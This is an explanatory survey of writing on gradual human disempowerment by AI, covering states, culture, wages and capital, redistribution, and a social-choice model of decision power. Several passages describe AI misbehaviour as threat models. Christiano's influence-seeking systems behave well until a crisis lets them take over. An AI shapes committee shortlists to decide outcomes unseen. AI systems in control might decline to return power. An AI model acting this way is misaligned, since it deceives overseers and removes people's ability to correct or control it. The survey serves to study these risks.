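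### The state

Governments need soldiers and officials from their citizens as well as taxes. Soldiers sometimes refuse to put down a revolt, as when much of the Petrograd garrison joined the revolution of February 1917. Officials can delay an order, leak it or resign. If machines did the policing and the paperwork, and automated firms paid the taxes, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk.

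Oil-rich countries offer a rough preview of how governments might treat people whose taxes they no longer need. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages, and they cannot vote their government out. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The comparison suggests that a government's need for tax revenue is one influence on how it treats its citizens, and that strong institutions can outlast that need. Neither country is a full test, because both still need human soldiers and officials.

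*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a way that people's loss of influence could become irreversible. It treats policy myopia as a mechanism by which institutions take power away from people, rejecting the standard description of it as a habit of attending to conspicuous but minor issues while neglecting serious but less noticeable ones. On this account, every time a decision bypasses people, they lose some of the expertise and social standing they would need to contest the next one. They keep their votes and formal authority but eventually cannot use them to change anything. This may be too pessimistic about routine matters, since officials who no longer process simple cases might have more time to understand the difficult ones.

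### Culture

People have always made culture, such as songs, sermons and political slogans, and decided which parts of it to repeat. This has limited harmful ideas, because an idea that ruined everyone who held it would have no one left to spread it.

AI can now do some of the work of making and selecting content. One machine can write an article, another can recommend it, and a third can summarise it for someone who never opens it. If machines also did much of the reading and buying, ideas could spread without appealing to people. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-generated content could appeal to people too strongly by exploiting their weaknesses.

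Kulveit has since argued that economic remedies for disempowerment tend to ignore where people's preferences come from. If machines had shaped what people want, people would have little control even with an economy that responded perfectly to those wants and elections that counted every vote. But parents, priests and advertisers have always shaped people's wants too, so the argument needs an account of when such influence becomes a loss of agency.

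### How losses spread

People normally use one institution to correct another. If companies mistreat workers, voters can ask the state to regulate them. If the state misbehaves, newspapers can expose it and taxpayers can resist. *Position* argues that pressure in one system spreads to the others, which weakens this defence.

Consider a government that wants to keep people in important jobs. Companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on persuading the public. The government also wants the tax revenue, and fears that rival countries will automate their industries and armies first. As people lose their jobs, they have less money to fund campaigns and no work to withdraw. (The effects on wages and ownership are the subject of the next section.)

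Co-ordinated restraint in deploying AI might break the cycle, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that it would be harder to achieve than a pause in AI development. Restraint needs agreement from every firm, government and individual with something to gain from using the most capable systems, while a pause needs it only from those able to build them.

### Why obedient AI might not be enough

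Much AI safety research aims to make each system do what its user or developer wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because users include companies, ministries and political parties as well as individuals.

Suppose that a hundred competing firms each have a perfectly obedient AI. Every manager asks it how to cut costs, and it recommends replacing most of the staff. Any manager who declines will have higher costs than the other ninety-nine. Every AI has obeyed and each manager has received good advice, but the workforce as a whole has lost its ability to strike, which perhaps none of the managers wanted.

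The argument that people could lose influence without a takeover applies even if AI does what people tell it to, whereas most warnings about AI concern systems that disobey. It still depends on the claim that people with obedient AI would be unable to stop the process, and critics have focused on that claim.

### Slow failure and sudden collapse

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), described a slow loss of control that begins with a problem of measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, but much less well for other goals. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them decide whether they should. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between progress on the two kinds of goal.

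In his account, police forces end up suppressing complaints because their superiors count them. Advisers convince investors that their money has changed the world. People correct the measures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for people to work out, so automated trial and error produces those too. Since many people really are getting richer, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

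This gives a reason why people might not notice, which the six premises lack. But Christiano was describing what would happen if developers failed to make AI systems try to do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues claim that people would gradually lose influence even if developers succeeded.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Training could favour them because performing well is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until a war or cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order that nobody carries out. By the definitions used here, that would be a takeover.

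Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, argued in the comments on Christiano's essay that a long period of partial human control was unlikely. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said that the most likely outcome was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. He had also accepted that in the bad cases the slow stage could be short, perhaps about a year before a robot takeover.

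In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt attack by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from AI systems, none of which has to be especially powerful, gradually make society fragile until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is a story set in 2040, and its figures are not forecasts. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to co-ordinate a response.

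Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have recovered from collapse, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. This supports the claim that a shock could spread everywhere more than the claim that nobody could recover, since most economies did recover from the pandemic. In her accumulative hypothesis, institutions stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that could run smoothly while ignoring people. Her hypothesis matters here mainly because it shows how harms that seem manageable one at a time could combine.

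### Whether people would stand by

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technical progress and a largely passive public. He says their scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it.

People respond to what they believe is happening, so fear of AI could change the course of AI development before the most capable systems exist. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He proposes the term *social singularity* for a point at which responses to an expected technological singularity become strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly even preventing the technological singularity.

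Jedlička identifies several factors that could change how disempowerment unfolds. Workers could organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machinery in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023. People who depend on the AI industry could form a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists". Regulation already differs between the United States, China and the European Union, so disempowerment might advance at different speeds or stop in some places. Personal relationships with AI could speed up or slow disempowerment. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, but he also expects some people to rebel against machines that limit their freedom.

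Some of this criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. The complaint about uninterrupted progress better fits another of Jedlička's examples, Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI, which explicitly assumes no outside disruption. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could still hold if AI development paused several times, as long as the incentive to replace people returned after each pause.

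A harder question for Jedlička is whether resistance would still work. Hollywood's striking writers had leverage because studios needed them. The Luddites were easier to defeat because employers had machines that could do the work and a government willing to defend them. Jedlička's critique is therefore strongest while institutions still depend on people. A public reaction during those years could change the outcome, but a revolt might achieve very little once machines run the factories and the police. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order.

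### Whether loyal advisers would prevent it

Suppose developers solve the technical problem, and anyone can have a capable, honest and loyal AI adviser. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then foresee the loss of influence. They would ask their advisers where different ways of running a company or country would lead, and reject any that left them powerless.

Shareholders want to keep their shares, directors their seats, and ministers their jobs, so each has a selfish reason to ask for advice and act on it, even if they aren't wise or public-spirited. Even if institutions deceived most of the public, their leaders would be unlikely to let those institutions deceive them too. An owner could also let an AI make every business decision and still choose how to spend the profits.

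*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical review, suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", because people are often selfish and incompetent and a better decision-maker might give them more control over what happens to them. People would still have effective influence, however few decisions they made themselves, if the machine would act differently whenever they wanted something different. The review puts the risk from gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI.

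Kulveit first replies that companies and states would have AI advisers too. He imagines a world in which individuals have 60% of the agency, and companies and states have 20% each. If everyone gets AI, the companies and states can afford to run it with far more computing power. Today, someone suing a large company faces better-paid lawyers, but lawyers on both sides think with human brains, so the weaker side can sometimes outwit the stronger. Kulveit would not expect a cheap personal model to outwit the best model that a corporation can buy.

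The critics answer that companies belong to people. But Kulveit doubts that chief executives and prime ministers direct their institutions as fully as this suggests. These leaders gain money and status by serving the institution's interests, and may sincerely believe those interests are their own. A loyal AI adviser might also be unable to help. It could tell a citizen that only a major reform of government would preserve human influence, then decline to help achieve it because the law forbade it.

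The second reply is that competition may favor teams that don't require human control. One team of people and AI might tell its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while another adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. If that condition slows the second team's growth, the first will hold a growing share of their combined resources. For example, if the two teams start out equal and the first grows by 30% a year and the second by 25%, the first will have about 76% of the total after thirty years.

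That is a large shift, but the second team is still more than 800 times as rich as when it started, and it keeps that wealth unless the first can take it away. The result also depends entirely on how much the condition slows growth. Waiting a week for a committee would be a serious delay when machines could simulate its meeting in seconds, but reserving the right to change an AI's goals might cause almost no delay. If so, the first team's members would have no reason to give up that right, and a loyal AI would not ask them to. Safety checks could still take a long time, and a team willing to accept a 90% chance that its next system is loyal will move faster than one that waits for proof.

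One of Kulveit's co-authors has said he is unsure whether even fully loyal advisers would fail, and that the answer depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Better advisers could negotiate agreements that people cannot, but they could also find better ways to cheat. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but cut the project back to almost nothing for lack of funding.

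A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thinks the problem is technical after all and that *corrigibility*, usually meaning an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, would solve it, though researchers' definitions vary. A system that aimed to keep people able to correct it might warn them when they were losing that ability, while one that only followed instructions might not.

The loyal-adviser objection is a strong reason to doubt that every human would become a passenger, because somebody with access to good advice will probably want to keep power. It is a weaker reason to expect that most people would keep theirs. Owners who followed their advisers' recommendations could keep control of automated companies while most people lost influence over both the companies and the state. A few people would then rule, though Kulveit concedes that personal advisers would help ordinary people somewhat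 in resisting this. His paper recommends developing such advisers, among other remedies.

### What would count as evidence

Five of the six premises are mainly empirical. The first is partly a value judgement, because people disagree about what it means for an institution to serve them well. The observations below would count against each premise.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
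| Institutions serve people tolerably well now | Public wishes already have almost no effect on what institutions do, so there is little influence to lose |
| They do so partly because they need people | Governments that stop needing citizens' taxes and labour remain just as responsive for generations |
| Machines can supply what people supply | Important roles still need people after long and well-funded attempts to automate them |
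| Competition forces replacement | Organisations that keep people in charge hold their own against those that don't |
| Votes, purchases and protests will not make up the difference | The public keeps forcing changes on heavily automated companies and agencies that oppose them |
| Losses spread and become permanent | People who lose influence over one institution regularly use another to win it back |

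History offers evidence on the first two, but it does not fully test the second, because every government so far has needed people. The last is the hardest to test, because people may still be able to reverse a loss they have not yet reversed.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for earlier signs of lost influence in how people use language models. It studies *situational disempowerment*, in which an exchange distorts someone's view of reality, leads them to judgements that are not authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their values. Deferring to an AI does not count by itself, which is sensible, because a patient who follows good medical advice has not lost anything. The paper distinguishes situational disempowerment from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with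 AI alone, so the first people to lose influence might lose it to other people who work with AI.

Researchers would have to follow governments and companies over time to learn whether they have become less responsive, because evidence about conversations cannot show this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests using long-term studies and statistical forecasting to detect disempowerment in armed forces before its worst effects, but says that the concept still needs a formal definition. Researchers would also need to find the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence, and to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them. The same software could do either, depending on whether its users could still refuse its advice and have their refusal take effect.

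## Work, wages and ownership when machines do everything better

A refusal usually works because it costs somebody money, and employers often make concessions before anyone refuses. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that do their engineers' laundry. The laundry brings in no revenue, but engineers who leave are expensive to replace.

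Most people get this leverage from their work. If machines could do all of that work better, people would need to find something others would still pay them for, live on what they owned, or rely on others being willing to support them.

### What sets a wage once machines can do the job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models pay in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with computers, given enough computing power. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since the machines only have to match people and may do so at enormous cost. He also assumes the supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy machines use.

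The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing assigned to the work, and *α* is the computing it takes to replace one unit of labour.

Work is a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work or its value also grows without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include food, energy, science, policing and decision-making. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its value stays within bounds. Hospitality, literature, academic economics and the work of judges may be supplementary. Supplementary work can still be important to people, who might care more about who judges their trials than who runs their power stations.

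In the model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people kept all electrical repairs to themselves, for example, the number of repairers would stay roughly the same while machines produced more and more of everything else. Repairs would become scarcer and more expensive until it was worth using some computing on them. People could still do repairs alongside the machines but could no longer hold up growth by stopping.

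From then on, a worker's wage settles at the value of the computing they save. This equals *A* × *α*, where *A* is the output that one more unit of computing would produce and *α* is the amount of computing needed for the most computationally demanding task the worker can do. Supplementary work left to people pays less than this, because otherwise it would be worth automating.

Suppose a machine could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with $20 of computing. An employer would have no reason to pay the bookkeeper more than $20 an hour. If the computing cost halves every year, that limit falls to $10 after one year and about 63 cents after five. The bookkeeper might find another job that costs more to do by machine. In the model, the halving cannot continue forever, because both *A* and *α* eventually settle at positive values.

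Restrepo proves, however, that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as people did before it arrived. If average pay outside the zone fell below that amount, moving people in would raise total output. But in a competitive market, any change that raised output would already have happened, so average pay cannot fall that far. Individual workers, such as the bookkeeper, can still lose badly if others gain.

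### How labour's share can vanish without a pay cut

Total wages can hold steady while becoming a negligible part of the economy. Suppose wages start at 60% of all income and their total stays the same while the economy grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, income is 1.3^20 ≈ 190 times as large, and wages are about 0.3% of it.

Workers lose almost all their leverage, though. In the model's final state, output is the sum of what computing produces and what people produce, so if everyone stopped work, the economy would lose only output equal to their wages. A general strike, which would have been catastrophic at the start, would reduce output by about 0.3%. Restrepo's title refers to this change, since the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but after AGI they would not be missed.

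Restrepo compares human and machine computing to suggest how far the share could fall. By his figures, a brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. The world's computers perform about 10^21, but he cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10^54. That estimate is extremely speculative, but his argument holds even if only a small part of the increase occurs.

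Workers could become much richer even as their share of income disappeared, though they might still have no bargaining power. In an extension of Restrepo's model, machines also do science. If computing grows at a rate *g*, technology grows at *g*/*β* and output at *g*/*β* + *g*, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equations imply that production workers' wages grow at the same rate as technology. With *g* at 15% and *β* at 1, wages would grow by 15% a year and output by 30%.

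### Doubts about the model

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain as reliably as he suggests. His proof compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already benefit from machines and could lose some of those gains. Thompson and his colleagues cite research finding that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

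The proof also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the zone without AGI needed land, its workers would compete with machines for it. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, so the reply is reassuring mainly to people who own land.

Machines may never be able to replace people in some work. Sport, for instance, is valuable partly because people struggle at it. But Thompson and colleagues point out that output can keep rising as long as machines do a large enough set of tasks, even if they don't do all of them. Athletes could therefore keep their jobs while workers' overall share of income falls.

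An essential task that machines could never do would make a larger difference. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines often find everyday physical skills harder than abstract reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) combines cognitive work *C* and physical work *P* in the formula

*Y* = *A* × *C*^(1−*β*) × *P*^*β*

where *A* now stands for technology and *β* for the weight of physical work in output. If machines take over the cognitive work but one essential physical task always needs people, labour's share settles at *β* instead of zero. With *β* at 0.3, workers would keep 30% of a growing economy, and their wages would grow with it.

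In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that if growth continues and labour keeps a fixed share of income, wages must rise without limit. The reward for inventing a machine to do the last human task then rises too. Labour could keep its share forever only if that task were impossible to automate at any price, which seems unlikely for anything a human body can do.

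*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a different bottleneck: checking the machines' work. It argues that using large numbers of AI agents without enough human oversight would produce worthless output that looked valuable and reduced the economy's capital. The economy would therefore still need people to set aims, verify results and accept liability. This does not refute Restrepo on his own assumptions, because checking is work that AGI, as he defines it, can do. But it is a good objection if people cannot tell which AI checkers to trust.

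### What the figures show so far

Labour's share of income is a better test of Restrepo's conclusion than employment figures, because everyone could have a job in an economy where that share was close to zero. Capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share recently reached 44% in one measure of US businesses outside farming, but that its share in the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Neither series shows that AI caused the change, and even at 44%, most of the income goes to workers.

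Drago and Laine claimed in April 2025 that AI was already causing layoffs and leading firms to hire fewer junior analysts. Cuts at particular firms do not show whether workers as a whole are worse off, since some of those who lost jobs will have found others. Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in those two countries, governments would depend much less on what people earn.

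Adoption could also be slow even after a machine can do the job. One analysis that Thompson and colleagues cite estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employers would still find people cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The bookkeeper's five-year slide started with a machine that cost $20 an hour. If the machine had started at $20,000 an hour, its cost would have taken ten years of halving to reach about $20.

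### Comparative advantage and the horse

Many people expect paid work to survive because of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo used to explain trade. Someone who is worse than everyone else at everything is still least bad at something, and others gain by paying them to do it. The economics writer Noah Smith applies this principle to AI in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

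In his example, an hour's medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI conducts it and $200 if a human doctor does, but the same computing could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. The best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor to see the patient, which produces $2,200. The doctor keeps the job, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much, because the computing is worth more in engineering.

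Restrepo agrees that people could still have work, but not that they would specialise in essential work of their own. When one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative prices. Once there is enough computing to do all the $2,000 engineering, the extra computing goes to medicine. The human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour as the AI, and so can earn only a fifth of what an hour of that computing costs. If the computing costs $50 an hour, the doctor earns $10 an hour.

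Smith replies that however abundant AI becomes, a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it, so using it for anything else will mean giving up more and more. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing instead settles at a constant level, because supply grows along with demand. Their disagreement about wages is over whether valuable new uses for computing appear faster than new computing does.

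Horses are the usual counterexample. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith attributes this mainly to their need for urban land for stables and human time for their care, both of which had become more profitable to use in other ways. Feed mattered less because calories were getting cheaper. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before. It argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people can keep a comparative advantage even while many lose their jobs and wages collapse.

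Under comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides, but the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. Suppose a person's work saves $30 of computing a day while food and shelter cost $40. The person has a comparative advantage and a job but cannot afford food and shelter. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will keep inventing profitable ways to work with machines and will spend the new wealth on human pursuits. According to a commenter, even its author conceded that comparative advantage does not guarantee enough to eat.

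Smith argues that people can keep well-paid work if something limits AI without limiting them, such as a shortage of chips. But if more energy and land were all it took to make more AI, people could be displaced as horses were, because demand from AI could price them out of what they need to live. He thinks chips may well be the tighter limit, because the cost of building a chip factory has tended to double every four years. When he reposted the essay two years later, he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

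Forecasts of which condition will hold are guesses. Drago and Laine quote Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, who put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

### Living as retired owners

The economist Robin Hanson and others have argued that people who cannot earn a living could live like pensioners, on the income from their investments, while machines do the work. In a fast-growing economy, even a small holding might be enough to live on very well.

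If an owner earns 20% a year on their wealth, spends a quarter of that return and reinvests the rest, their wealth grows by 15% a year. It would grow by 20% if they spent nothing. The table shows the effect of different spending rates over 50 years.

| Part of the return spent | Wealth, as a multiple of the starting amount | Original share left, relative to owners who spend nothing |
|---|---|---|
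| None | 9,100 | 100% |
| A quarter | 1,084 | 12% |
| Half | 117 | 1.3% |
| All | 1 | 0.01% |

The owner who spends a quarter is more than a thousand times as rich as at the start, but their wealth relative to owners who reinvest everything has fallen to 12% of its original level. This decline hardly matters for living comfortably, but it matters a great deal for controlling companies or bidding against others for things in fixed supply.

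Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about human owners. They argue that accumulating capital used to be partly self-defeating, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. If robots can use the hammers, capital stays productive as it accumulates, and nearly all wealth eventually goes to those who start rich, save the most and choose investments for long-run growth. A family that spends its fortune could never earn it back. Trusts that stop heirs from spending the money would therefore have a large advantage, as would charitable foundations that spend slowly.

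Most people would start retirement with very little. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the stock that American households owned in public companies in 2023:

- the richest 1% held 54%;
- the next 9% held 39%;
- the next 40% held 6%;
- the poorer half held 1%.

A house is not much of a substitute, because it does not help produce chips, robots or energy. Ordinary investors also find it hard to buy into the private companies where much of the growth may happen. So for most people, the retired-owner argument depends more on which humans own the machines than on whether humans own them at all.

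The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that humans as a group would keep control even if they started out owning everything. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats held most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment, yet industrialists overtook the aristocrats within a century or two. Wealth took new forms that landowners did not understand, and most of the growth came from new firms, which often paid for their expansion mostly from their own profits.

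Commenters on the post dispute the history. One says the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replies that surviving title-holders are a tiny remnant of the old landowning class. The comparison is also legally imperfect, because industrialists could own factories but AI systems currently cannot own anything. They might not need to if their human owners approved whatever they proposed. Another comment applies the loyal-adviser objection to capital, arguing that if developers could make AI both loyal and competitive, humans would be like an aristocracy whose engineers and factory managers all worked loyally to enrich it.

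### Whether property rights would hold

Shares and title deeds are worth something only while courts and police enforce them. Owners who no longer worked would depend on that enforcement while contributing nothing that the state or the machines needed.

Drago and Laine use the term *intelligence curse* for the danger that powerful organisations will lose their financial motive to look after people once AI supplies the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues also describe this danger. For instance, a government would get no return on schools if graduates had no work to do. The term comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

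Even among oil-rich autocracies, how ordinary people fare varies. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in severe poverty.

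Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers choose policies according to the threats they see to their own survival. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during an armed rebellion. If they are right, rulers who don't need people's money may still look after those they fear, though an automated army and police force could remove that fear too.

Trammell and Patel think that democracy could outlast the need for human labour. They suggest that power may come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI could spread destructive power widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They hope that societies could find a less dangerous version of this power that still gave everyone a say. A commenter who helped write the gradual disempowerment paper replies that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on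 machines, and that they would give the state a reason to see a large, free population as a danger. The reply seems stronger than the suggestion, since governments usually watch and disarm people who threaten mass destruction.

### What redistribution would require

Paying for redistribution could be the easy part. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving a small share of rapidly growing output to workers whose labour has lost its value. Suppose income starts at 100 units, 60 of which are wages, and then all wages disappear. After ten years of 30% annual growth, income would be 1,379 units, and replacing the lost wages would take about 4.4% of it.

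The early years would be harder, since replacing those wages after two years of the same growth would take 36% of income. Drago and Laine add that growth fast enough to fund a generous basic income may arrive only with general-purpose robots, and office workers could lose their jobs before then. They also doubt that governments would try, citing a history of inequality in which large reductions came from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy.

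Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics within a democracy, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. They worry more about competition between countries. Factories that need no workers can operate almost anywhere, and fast growth lets owners move their wealth by investing new profits abroad. If capital starts evenly divided between two countries and all new profits go to the one with lower taxes, that country has twice as much as the other after about eight years at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon be too strong for others to punish.

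Taxing land would avoid this problem because owners cannot move it. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so such taxes could pay for a modest basic income, though they would do little to limit inequality. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steep, internationally co-ordinated tax on capital itself, with especially high rates on large inheritances.

The state could redistribute income or ownership. A household that lives on a monthly payment can lose it at the next budget, and without jobs its members can't strike in protest. Shares would give the household property to defend in court and a vote at company meetings, although the vote would have little effect if machines decided what the company does. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital would keep power as well as income widely spread. Otherwise, they remark, the state might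 as well own everything and divide the proceeds equally.

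## How decisions move from people to machines

A vote at a shareholders' meeting, in a parliament or on a hospital board matters only if that body's decisions can still change what happens. Machines can gain influence over such a body without anyone changing its rules. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure that influence. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher, both at the American research organisation RAND. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

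### Who has to agree

A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four members are also decisive, but not minimal, because the other three would still be a majority if one left. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

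Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

- **Distribution:** how decisive coalitions are spread, for instance whether many different groups can settle matters or only a few.
- **Minimal size:** how few members are enough to decide.
- **Composition:** who belongs to the minimal coalitions, and especially how many of them are human.

They also describe three ways in which AI reduces human agency. One is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the committee's five members leave and nobody replaces them, two votes are enough to decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.

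*AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. The table shows what happens to the ten minimal coalitions as AI systems take over seats one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, nine of the ten coalitions need a machine's vote, and people can decide by themselves only if all three agree. With three AI members, the machines can decide alone, and people need at least one machine's vote to decide anything. The minimum coalition size is three in every row, so tracking size alone would not reveal this change.

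Counting coalitions leaves out how the members vote. Two AI members that were copies of one model might always vote alike. They would then need only one human ally, while the people would need all three human votes. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the pair would win seven decisions out of eight. But three AI members that faithfully represented three different people would leave those people in charge, even though the table would show that machines could decide alone.

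### Choosing the options

Under *AI agenda control*, machines influence which options reach the people who decide. Suppose all five committee members are human and must spend a grant on a clinic, a school or a road. Their preferences are:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clinic | School | Road |
| 2 | School | Road | Clinic |
| 1 | Road | Clinic | School |

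In a straight vote between two options, the five-member committee prefers the clinic to the school by 3 to 2, the school to the road by 4 to 1, and the road to the clinic by 3 to 2. Suppose an AI system has no vote but draws up a shortlist of two. If it leaves out the road, the clinic wins. If it leaves out the clinic, the school wins, and if it leaves out the school, the road wins. The AI can therefore determine the result through its choice of shortlist, even though the vote is free and honest and all ten possible three-member majorities are entirely human.

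Preferences don't always run in a circle like this. Often one option would beat each of the others, and it wins in any voting order as long as it is on the list. But an AI that controls the list can leave it out. Economic theorists have also found conditions under which whoever makes the proposals gets their favourite outcome even when voters look ahead.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about options they never saw. Clerks, civil servants and search engines have long had some of this power. AI could differ in scale, since a single model might prepare shortlists for thousands of committees and leave the same options off all of them. Committee members who can add their own proposals are much safer, as long as they don't depend on the same AI to learn what is possible.

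Even advice that people are free to ignore might narrow their choices over time. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a simulation in which an AI slightly nudges a person towards the action it calculates is most valuable. The simulated people lost a significant share of their options, but kept them when the AI also estimated their future agency and penalised choices that would reduce it. Because the result depends on how the simulation represents people, it is a reason to look for the effect in real life, not evidence that it happens there.

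### The end state and why it might be permanent

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A proposal passes only if every member of that coalition agrees, and nobody else's agreement is needed. If the coalition has one member, social choice theorists call that member a dictator.

"All choices" includes the choice of who decides, so outsiders who wanted their votes back would need the coalition's consent. But the condition does not by itself imply that machines are in charge. A committee of five people that required unanimity on everything would also have only one minimal coalition, consisting of all five members. Distinguishing that committee from a dictatorship or from rule by machines requires the measures of size and composition.

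Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state in which AI systems were in control:

- The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, and they might not.
- People would depend on AI much more, and might no longer have the skills or expertise to take over.
- Removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be very costly and complex.

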